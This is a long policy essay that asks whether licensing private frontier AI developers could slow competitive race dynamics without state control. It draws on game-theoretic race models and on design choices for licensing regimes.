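# Whether Licensing Private AI Developers Can Prevent a Race Without State Control

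## Races, licenses and degrees of state control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. In the United States these companies are private, and as of December 2026 no federal law requires them to get permission before training or releasing a model. Proposals to change this range from compulsory safety reports to nationalization. In one family of proposals between these extremes, the companies keep their models, staff and shareholders, but a standards-setting regulator decides who may operate. This regulator writes binding safety requirements for models but does not build or own them. Its main tool is the license, a legal permission that a company needs to train or release a frontier model and that the regulator can refuse or revoke.

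An early licensing proposal appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers at universities, policy institutes and AI companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives three reasons for singling out frontier models: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and capabilities spread quickly from one developer to others. It calls for safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. Licensing is one option for securing compliance, alongside a supervisory authority with power to punish violations. Developers would need a license to deploy a model and "potentially" one to develop it.

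Their concern was public safety. Some later advocates of binding rules claim that such rules would also calm the competition between developers. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that no lab would lose ground by investing in safety if the law held every lab to the same standard. One worry about such rules is where the government's power could lead, since a government that can stop a company from operating has a good deal of leverage over everything else the company does.

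### A month of testing

Suppose a lab has finished training a model and its safety team asks for another month of testing, but a rival will launch a comparable product in two weeks. According to Thomas, a delay like this means the lab deploys later, loses customers, and may lose the investors whose money buys compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that training takes) for the next model. The extra month lowers the chance of serious harm, but most of that harm would fall on people outside the company, and the company has little commercial reason to count their share. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls the uncounted part the hazard externality. The rival's managers are making the same calculation about the first lab, so both labs may well skip the extra month of testing, though each would have done it if the other had too.

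Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because rivals might get ahead. Even a developer that isn't reckless can feel this pressure, and the rival doesn't have to be close, because the developer is reacting to its own guess about the rival's launch date. The usual remedy is a common rule that binds every competing developer equally, so that none loses its place by obeying. For example, under a common rule on testing, two rival labs could both take a month to test.

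Thomas gives two real cases. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, dropped a safety guarantee it had attached to new releases, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shortened its testing before deployment. Thomas concludes that competition left Anthropic no choice, which may be too generous. A company that wanted to release sooner anyway, to please investors or because it had come to think the guarantee pointless, would also have good reason to cite its rivals, and the two motives look alike from outside. The difference matters for licensing because a rule that binds every developer frees a company that wanted to wait, but a company that never wanted to wait will look for ways around it.

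A short lead may also be worth more than it used to be. AI systems already do some of the research that goes into their successors. If that becomes a repeating cycle, known as recursive self-improvement, a lab that is one month ahead could use the month to pull further ahead. Labs can therefore rush during research, to train stronger models, as well as at release, by cutting testing short. A license that requires a fixed set of tests addresses rushed releases, but rushed research calls for a pace limit, which is a rule on how fast capabilities may advance rather than how safe a model must be.

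### Who is racing, and for how much

The main American frontier developers in December 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft run cloud data centers that some of these labs depend on, and Nvidia supplies chips. China's leading labs are mostly private or partly private firms, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes Beijing as steering them rather than seizing them. A US license would not cover what those labs train in China, so a common rule made in Washington would apply to only part of the race.

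Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, the largest share offering on record, and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). OpenAI, still private, was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend as much as a combined $828 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other infrastructure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026).

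### Eight degrees of government involvement

Arguments about the state taking over AI tend to hang on the word "nationalization", which The Cairo Review finds too blunt. Formal seizure is only the outer edge of a continuum, and governments have many ways to steer a company long before they reach it. Eight rungs cover most of the distance, from the lightest to the heaviest:

1. A voluntary pledge. Companies promise something, and no penalty follows if they break the promise. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document on safety controls and audits that President Trump called "morally binding". In December the signers set dates, including a promise to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but the commitments remain voluntary, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors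 to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported.
2. A disclosure duty. The law makes companies report what they are building and what their tests found. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to require developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
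3. An audit duty. An outsider has to check the company, whether or not the company wants it. American securities law already works this way for money: a listed company must have independent accountants audit its annual accounts. Anthropic took on that duty when it listed its shares. A safety audit duty would extend the idea from the accounts to the models.
4. A license. A brokerage firm in the United States may not trade securities unless it belongs to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, fines them, and can bar a firm from the business for good.
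5. Case-by-case approval of releases. Officials decide, model by model, what may go out and to whom. In 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of an Anthropic model called Mythos 5.
6. Direction of what is built. The government tells a company what to make, or on what terms to supply it. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of a manufacturer's other customers. A dispute in early 2026 raised the prospect of something similar for AI. Anthropic had ruled out two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War reportedly pushed back against those limits.
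7. Part ownership. The government buys or takes shares. It holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI labs.
8. Full ownership. The government possesses the developer or its models. No American AI lab is in this position. The nearest American precedent is nuclear: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of fissile material and of nearly every plant that produced it.

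Advocates of licensing want regulated private development, which includes disclosure duties, audit duties and licenses. A pledge does not qualify because it is not binding. State control begins with case-by-case approval and also includes direction. In both, the government decides what a private developer builds, releases or sells, and to whom, without owning the company. State ownership means full ownership. Partial ownership is harder to classify because shares may or may not carry a say in decisions. The US government took no board seat when it bought a stake in Intel in 2025, and a minority stake like that can leave a company freer than a strict approval regime would.

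The most important distinction is between a license and case-by-case approval. The difference is narrow, because a government can keep a finished model off the market under either arrangement. Thomas illustrates licensing with a hypothetical model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. Rules already in force then require more safety tests, and bad results block the release until the lab fixes the problem. The lab could read those rules before it trained the model, and its rivals face the same ones. If the lab thinks the decision is wrong, it can appeal, ultimately to a court.

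In the Fable 5 restriction, according to The Cairo Review, the government believed it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards but gave no evidence or specifics, and cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision. Customers also lose access to the model in Thomas's story, but there the decision follows a published rule that the developer can plan for.

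The Cairo Review instead divides state control into stages of escalation. The first is visibility (reporting, evaluations, security requirements), followed by conditional permission for training runs and deployments, and then operational integration with defense and intelligence agencies. Seizure becomes a serious option only if those stages disappoint the government or a crisis intervenes. The article calls the early part of this sequence "soft nationalization", and it is already under way in the United States. On that usage a license is itself a stage of nationalization, so by definition licensing cannot avoid state control. The question stays open if state control has the narrower meaning of power over particular decisions. The article's factual claim holds under either meaning: each dispute over a dangerous model gives agencies a reason to escalate, and little in the present arrangement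 pushes them to pull back.

The degree of state control on paper does not always match the degree in practice. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order rejects licensing. Yet The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now think officials expect early access and continuous consultation before any major launch, whatever the order says. Under de facto licensing, companies need government approval in practice although no law requires a license. This can be worse for a developer than formal licensing, because there may be no written standard to meet and no refusal to appeal against.

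### One question in three parts

Whether licensing can prevent a race without state control depends on whether a license reduces the pressure to race, whether it weakens the profit incentive, and whether the scheme stays at the same degree of state control.

Competition and the pursuit of profit are separate reasons to develop AI quickly, though the same companies currently have both. Without rivals, Anthropic would still need revenue quickly. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company is unprofitable under standard accounting rules and has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, $70 billion of it within twelve months. A nonprofit or government lab, which has no shareholders, would still hurry if it feared that a rival company or country would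 reach the same goal first.

The pressure to race and the profit motive therefore need to be measured separately. The pressure to race can be measured by how much a developer gains by moving before its competitors, and whether a license shrinks that gain. The profit motive can be measured by how far a developer's income depends on releasing models early and widely, regardless of who else is in the market.

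It takes longer to judge whether a licensing system stays at its original degree of state control. Congress could pass a licensing law with published standards and a right of appeal, and after a few emergencies the regulator might be deciding each release by telephone. The statute's wording is therefore only partial evidence. It matters more whether officials still decide cases by written rules after a bad incident, when they are under the most pressure to improvise.

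A scheme can pass one of these tests and fail another. The White House accord leaves the companies in charge, so it poses little risk of state control. But Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop, and each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. An official who could hold back any launch might slow every developer at once, but that would be state control by definition. A regulator that issued only two licenses could reduce the number of competitors while giving each holder a protected market and larger profits to defend. A rule requiring the same month-long tests for every model would settle the safety team's argument with its managers, but it wouldn't change the lab's reasons to start training the next model sooner.

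## Why AI developers race and what would slow them

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (Oxford technical report, 2013; journal article, 2016) formalizes the worry about competition. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise there is a disaster. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by reducing safety, but this makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

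The formula gives a 50% risk of disaster for two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability and regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster, if capability varies over the same range as safety. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, the risk drops to zero. If the original two teams learn how capable each of them is, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

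The teams choose only once and the model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to estimate how long a lab would hold back a stronger system or what would persuade it to wait longer. Gan models the same conflict over time.

### What a lab chooses

Gan models what AI forecasters call the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates because AI helps with the research throughout. In the model, a lab at full speed needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and 3 months to cover the second.

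In the model, each lab decides only what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to customers. A lab can slow down by choosing a lower research share, but compute doubles every six months, so it does its later research with more chips. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% therefore moves the finish only from 18 months to about 22.

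A catastrophe here means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Part of the danger comes from using a model of a given capability, and it accumulates each month the model is in use. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both, and what a lab learns early still protects it later. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later capability level by about 64%.

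Delay therefore lets the lab reach each level knowing more about safety, but it also means more months exposed to risk there. V, the value of a month, is the net effect of one more month of delay. It is measured in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risk rates over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe, and a V of 1% means that another month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by 0.01.

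V can be negative. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, waiting would only lengthen their exposure, and neither a racing lab nor a regulator would have a reason to slow down. The case for delay in this model depends entirely on the assumption that safety research works if it has enough time.

### The prize for arriving early

A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab would have owned at the end of the period. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π, roughly the value of leading the market. Each lab tries to maximize

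e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

where H is the industry's cumulative hazard, T is the lab's own arrival date in months, r is the monthly discount rate and p is the lab's chance of winning the prize. In words, the payoff is the probability of survival, times a discount for waiting, times what the lab expects to own.

The contest determines p. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. At κ = 0, the winner is random and arrival dates don't matter. At very high values, whoever arrives first almost always wins. Gan uses 0.075, at which a lab that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together. If all three arrive a year earlier, nobody's odds change. Some lab gets the prize at any speed, so for the industry as a whole, the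 contest only makes labs hurry.

### When a lab accepts one more month

Now go back to the choice between waiting another month and pressing on. Under a common rule all the labs wait together. Their odds of the prize stay the same and the industry gets the full reduction in hazard, V. The only cost is that everyone's money arrives a month later, which costs r. The labs gain from more delay as long as V is above r, so they stop at

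V = r

Suppose instead that each lab decides alone, but the prize is still a lottery. With N labs, each is the source of one Nth of the hazard, so one lab's month of delay lowers the total by only V/N. That reduction protects all N labs, but the lab that waits counts only its own benefit, and it still pays the full r. It waits as long as V/N is above r, and stops at

V = Nr

The difference between r and Nr is the hazard externality.

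Once arrival dates affect the prize, a lab that waits also hands its rivals a month's lead. If the N labs were level before, the month costs it κ(N−1)/N² in probability of winning. The prize makes up a share π of everything the industry will own, and each lab expects to own one Nth of the total, so the lost probability is worth κ(N−1)π/N as a fraction of the lab's expected value. The lab waits only if V/N covers that loss as well as r. Multiplying by N gives the point at which racing labs stop slowing down:

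V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

Gan's main example has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month (3% a year), a κ of 0.075, and a prize worth half of what the industry will own. The common-rule hurdle is then 0.25%. The racing hurdle would be 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, without the contest. The contest adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, which brings the racing hurdle to about 8.3%. A racing lab refuses any month of delay that cuts cumulative hazard by less than that, although the three labs together would gain from a month that cut it by a thirtieth as much.

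| | Hurdle for one more month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in this table maximizes the labs' combined profit, without counting harm to the public or benefits to customers. So on these numbers, three self-interested companies that could bind one another would choose to take almost four times as long.

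Limiting research to 0.06% of a lab's compute would be very severe at first, when the lab would have to move almost all its research chips to other work. It would not be a lasting ban, though, because compute keeps doubling. After 69 months a lab has nearly 3,000 times as much compute, and 0.06% of that is more than three times the research compute with which a racing lab starts. The limit also slows labs directly. Requiring every lab to spend more on safety lowers the risk too, but labs offset part of that gain by racing faster.

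### How much of the race is the contest

The contest and the hazard externality reinforce each other, so it is hard to say how much of the race each one causes. Removing the contest alone lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first has to count all the hazard that its own research creates, the hurdle falls to r + κ(N−1)π/N, or 2.75%, labs put 3.1% of their compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 33%. Removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the gap. Most of the contest's effect depends on the externality, because a lab that counts a third of the hazard behaves as though every private benefit of speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

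When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, and the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

| Contest's share of the gap | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

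At the lower risk, the hazard externality is on average a bigger cause than the contest. The relative size of the two matters for a policy that addresses only one. Making labs pay for the harm they cause would address the externality, while making second place more profitable would address the contest. A common rule on research addresses both, so a regulator could write one without knowing how much each contributes.

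I would put much less weight on the percentages than on the direction, because none of the inputs is a measurement.

The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 policy proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which offers them "for the sake of example". The group also guesses that a strict system of risk assessments could lower the 75% to about 40%, and Gan uses that guess to set how quickly safety research yields benefits.

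No one has observed κ either. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, calculates that V is 8.3% at that point, and attributes to the contest the part of V that discounting and the hazard externality can't explain. A higher discount rate would shrink that part. If a lab's investors want 12% a year, r is 1% a month, and Nr accounts for 3 points of the 8.3 instead of 0.75. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle at 50%, and with κ held at 0.075 they race at the maximum of 95%. A longer period changes little. At 36 months, removing the contest still closes 65 points of the 71-point gap.

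The payoff also leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff period, which could either slow developers down or speed them up. Selling more services takes compute away from research, but customers pay for the best model available now, which gives developers a reason to hurry. Anthropic has $900 billion of spending commitments, so it can't consider only a prize at the end of the period.

### Slowing down alone

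In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition on pacing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that no lab was in a position to slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure".

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of what such a lab would achieve. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06% while the others stay free to choose, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three. A lab that cuts its share only to 10% achieves a similar proportion, 30% of the reduction from a common 10% limit. A pledge by all three labs to stay at 0.06% wouldn't hold. The value of a month there is only 0.25%, far below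 the 8.3% that a racing lab demands, so each lab would gain by breaking the pledge.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off, according to a summary of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work.

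The two results are compatible. Rivals slow down in Gan's example too, but not by enough, and whether they respond at all to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize. It is also hard to make a commitment convincing, because rivals have good reason to doubt such promises after Anthropic dropped its guarantee on new releases.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a large enough market could lead firms to race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris account that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why executives warn about catastrophe, keep building, and ask the government for rules that would bind their rivals too. Critics say instead that large companies want rules that protect them from new competitors.

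### Publishing every finding

Two things stop the race in Gan's model: a common rule, or every lab publishing its capability findings immediately. With immediate publication, all the labs work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead and there is no contest. Publication also removes the hazard externality. Because each lab's research advances the whole industry, it affects the shared hazard and everyone's arrival date in the same proportion. Each lab therefore weighs the full hazard against r, as the industry would under a common rule, and average research falls to the same 0.06%. If the contest ended but the labs still worked separately, average research would be 0.33%.

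The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning when it suggests requiring labs to publish the work they do with compute set aside for safety. A company that used those chips for capability research would pay for all of the research, but its competitors would also benefit from it.

In practice, publication would fall well short of this. A lab that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and any research it kept private would again give labs a reason to hurry. Foreign labs, which Gan's model leaves out, could read the findings too. Publishing every advance would also spread dangerous capabilities, so a government that worried about misuse would be unlikely to require it.

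### Whether restraint can last

Labs in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep it, but real labs watch one another and adjust. This could make cooperation easier, since a lab that might cheat has to consider how its rival will respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when profit-maximizing firms that react to one another could slow down without government involvement.

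At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of public preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the danger grows with the distance. A firm's profit rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at rate β as its rival's capability grows.

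The outcome depends on the hazard of racing, averaged in a way that reflects how the firms discount the future:

- Below (1−g)(α−β), the firms can't sustain a slowdown. Either would do better by racing.
- Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other.
- Above (1−g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing isn't, because a leader gains by pausing even if its rival never does.

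In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. In units of initial profit, two level firms each get 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race. But if one firm is determined to race, the other does slightly worse by slowing down than by racing too. Two firms can therefore be stuck in a race even though both would prefer to pace together. A common rule would be easier to enforce here than in Gan's model, because neither firm would want to break it if it expected the other to obey.

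That changes if firms can hide what they are doing. Labs use models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and revealing it. A firm that cheats can race for the length of the lag before its rival notices. If g is one half, six months of secrecy is enough to build a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When the danger is in the middle range and its maximum is below the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. At high enough risk, pacing survives any lag, and at low risk, firms don't pace themselves even without one. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with employee-like access, could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models. For a licensing scheme built on mutual restraint, knowing what labs have in their data centers may matter more than testing what they are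 about to sell.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model knowing rivals' capabilities made disaster more likely. The two models differ in how a team can respond to what it learns. Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up in response when a rival does, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up. Which model fits better probably depends on how much of the race is left, because a lab that discovers near the finish that it has fallen behind may not have time to respond.

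Even great danger may not make firms slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the winner of a race gains a large advantage, players rush ahead "regardless of how large the catastrophe is", because the prospect of coming second removes the value of waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses makes the world safer for a while, because the danger depends on the most advanced system. A lab that expects someone else to build the dangerous system anyway has no such reason to stop, so it would be unwise to rely on fear alone to end the race.

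### When competition isn't too fast

All these arguments for slowing down assume a large danger, but competition can itself delay releases. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. Releasing early gains customers, which can push both firms to release too soon. But it also reveals whether the technology is safe, and if the two systems are similar, the rival learns this without releasing its own. When private testing isn't very informative, each firm may wait for the other to release first, so that they release later than would be best for their combined profit.

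This works because Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and prevent further harm. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a loss of control over AI, after which the firm may be unable to withdraw the system. Choi and colleagues also find that competition causes a race to the bottom under some conditions, and think direct regulation may be justified in those cases.

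Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, doubt the case for deliberate pacing for another reason. They see evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much that automation would speed up capabilities. Gan assumes a large speed-up in the model, with the same compute producing research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff period as at the start. Stretching the period to 36 months doesn't resolve the doubt, because that version keeps the probability of catastrophe at 75%. If a slower takeoff also gave people more time to notice and fix problems, the risk at full speed would already be below 75%.

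The results of Gan's model change if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Labs then race even without a contest, because discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push them past 50% research. At 10%, for example, another month of delay is worth 0.63% at the racing share, less than the 0.75% that a lab demands even when the prize is a lottery. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5 to 10%, but these aren't estimates for a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier than the average future.

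If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, a common rule would still slow the labs, because the value of a month is 0.63%, above the industry's hurdle of 0.25%. That value shrinks in proportion to cumulative hazard, so it reaches 0.25% when the probability is around 4%. Below that, labs that cared only about their combined profit would have no reason to agree to go slower than 50% research. In Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk case, the firms are also better off racing than pacing together.

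In both models, though, the only loss counted from a disaster is what the companies would have earned. A government would also count the people harmed, and might reasonably want a slower pace at a risk of 4%, or well below it. At that level of risk, the companies would all prefer to go faster even if they trusted one another, so a regulator would have to impose a speed limit on them and could not present it as their own preference.

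## What a license for frontier AI would require

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) reports that Microsoft's president soon made a similar request. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that attached conditions to the license. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), which develops the idea into a step-by-step procedure, a developer would have to manage its risks, test models before release, oversee its data and report harmful incidents, and the regulator could audit any company that applied.

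Anderljung and colleagues, writing in the same year, were more cautious. They would reserve licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that lighter rules can't handle, and they thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also wanted governments to invest first in standards and in ways of testing models against them. A regulator without such standards and tests has no good basis for refusing a license.

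Congress enacted none of this. "License" also covers several quite different schemes, and some of them would leave the race much as it is.

### The company or the model

A regulator can license the company, as it does with banks, or the product, as it does with drugs. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for frontier AI should apply mainly to the company. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe financial product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking because developers keep changing and running their models after release.

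Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a research secret, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A capable AI agent without knowledge of pathogens could become dangerous if it works with a weaker model that has it. Regulating models also requires deciding what counts as a new one, which is hard when developers constantly retrain, combine and build software around existing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the rules should be, and their approach would fit anything from a disclosure requirement to operating licenses like those for nuclear plants.

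A company license by itself would do little to prevent rushed launches, because a licensed developer could release one model after another without further approval, even if it was hurrying to beat a rival by two weeks. It does give the developer more reason to follow the rules, since a violation could threaten its whole business and not just one product. A model license requires the regulator to decide on every launch, which is a stronger check on dangerous models but also gives officials many more chances to interfere. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses both approaches, certifying each type of airplane and, separately, the factories that build them.

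### Who needs one

*Certified Safe* would cover any model whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. Developers can estimate this figure before they start training, and it roughly tracks capability. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold and still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It was one of a new family of models that improve when they use more computing power to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether the total should include failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data, both of which a company trying to avoid regulation would want to leave out.

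A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that training a model with the capabilities the threshold implies, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028. The regulator would then have reason both to raise the threshold, to avoid licensing every small firm with a few chips, and to lower it, because better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

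Requiring licenses based on what models can do would target the danger directly. However, nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it, and the rule would reward developers for not testing, since a developer that doesn't check whether its model can help design a weapon won't find out that it needs a license.

The remaining option is a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer, as an illustration, $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development. Spending changes more slowly than technology, and the rule would spare startups. A company might split itself into subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one. A spending threshold is also harder to avoid than a compute threshold, which matters if the aim is to slow a race. A lab can avoid a compute threshold by improving its models in ways the threshold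 doesn't measure, and the race then shifts to those improvements, but a lab can't easily compete at the frontier without spending the money.

In a Brookings article, Tom Wheeler argues that licensing would be impractical whatever the threshold. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio frequencies, from 2013 to 2017. In that time the agency shut down an illegal station made up of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expects "pirate AI" to flourish outside any licensing system because anyone can download an open AI model and modify it. He also argues that broadcasters kept the privileges of their licenses while lobbying away the duties. He would keep the standards and the regulator from Altman's proposal and apply them to everyone, but drop the license.

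The usual reply is that very few companies would need a license. The Federal Communications Commission oversees more than three million licenses, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. The data centers where these firms train their models are also much harder to hide than a transmitter. *Certified Safe* rates secret large-scale training as one of the easier problems to solve.

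This reply is stronger as an answer to concerns about a race than to concerns about misuse. A free model on a laptop may well help a criminal, but whoever modified it won't soon overtake OpenAI, so it gives OpenAI no reason to hurry. An unlicensed developer close to the frontier would, and there may be several, since a US license wouldn't bind China's labs. The complaint that licenses enrich the companies that hold them is harder to dismiss, because having few licensees makes that problem worse.

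### Training, internal use or release

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides a model's life into three stages that could each require a license: assembling the hardware, training, and deployment. In his example, Microsoft would get a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would get one to train a model there, then apply again before offering the model to customers. A lighter version requires only the deployment license, but makes it depend on how the developer trained the model.

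Requiring a license only at release would be too late for some dangers, because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists. Anderljung and colleagues add that developers use models internally and test them on paid workers long before launch, and that some models may never go on sale. They cite two American precedents for requiring permission earlier. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

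Internal use is the stage that matters most if AI does AI research. Suppose every lab has to wait three months for a release license. Each lab loses some sales, but none loses customers to the others, and all of them can keep doing research. Each can use its finished model to build the next one during the wait, so the lab with the best unreleased model pulls further ahead. A release license could even make the race less visible, because the strongest models would spend longer out of public view.

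A license for internal use would close this gap in principle. *Certified Safe* treats use by a lab's own staff as a form of deployment that needs approval, with fewer requirements on matters such as bias. But a lab can run a model on its own chips without customers noticing, and the paper ranks unapproved internal use among the hardest violations to prevent.

### One developer's application

*Certified Safe* bases its procedure mainly on how the FAA approves new airplanes and imagines a Federal AI Administration to run it. For example, a developer might plan to train a model with three times the threshold amount of computing.

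The developer first reports its plan to the agency, and the two talk informally about what the model might do and how to show that it is safe. The report alone gives no rival a reason to slow down. It could help if rivals learned of it, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model secrecy lets a firm cheat on mutual restraint. But an agency that has promised to protect trade secrets may have to keep the information confidential.

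The developer then applies to train the model. The application includes the model's design, the training data, a timetable, and a description of the developer's safety measures and data center security. It also forecasts how capable the model will be at set points during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks all this, and training can't begin until the agency authorizes it. The developer has a reason to forecast accurately, because it has to pay for security it doesn't need if it predicts too much, and it risks a pause halfway through training if it predicts too little.

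Of all the gates, the one before training has the best chance of changing how fast rival labs want to move, because it determines when they can start the next model. If the required safeguards take six months to build, a lab gains nothing by rushing to finish its design in two. Labs would still compete, since the first to complete its safeguards can start first, but they would be racing to build safeguards, which is a good deal less worrying.

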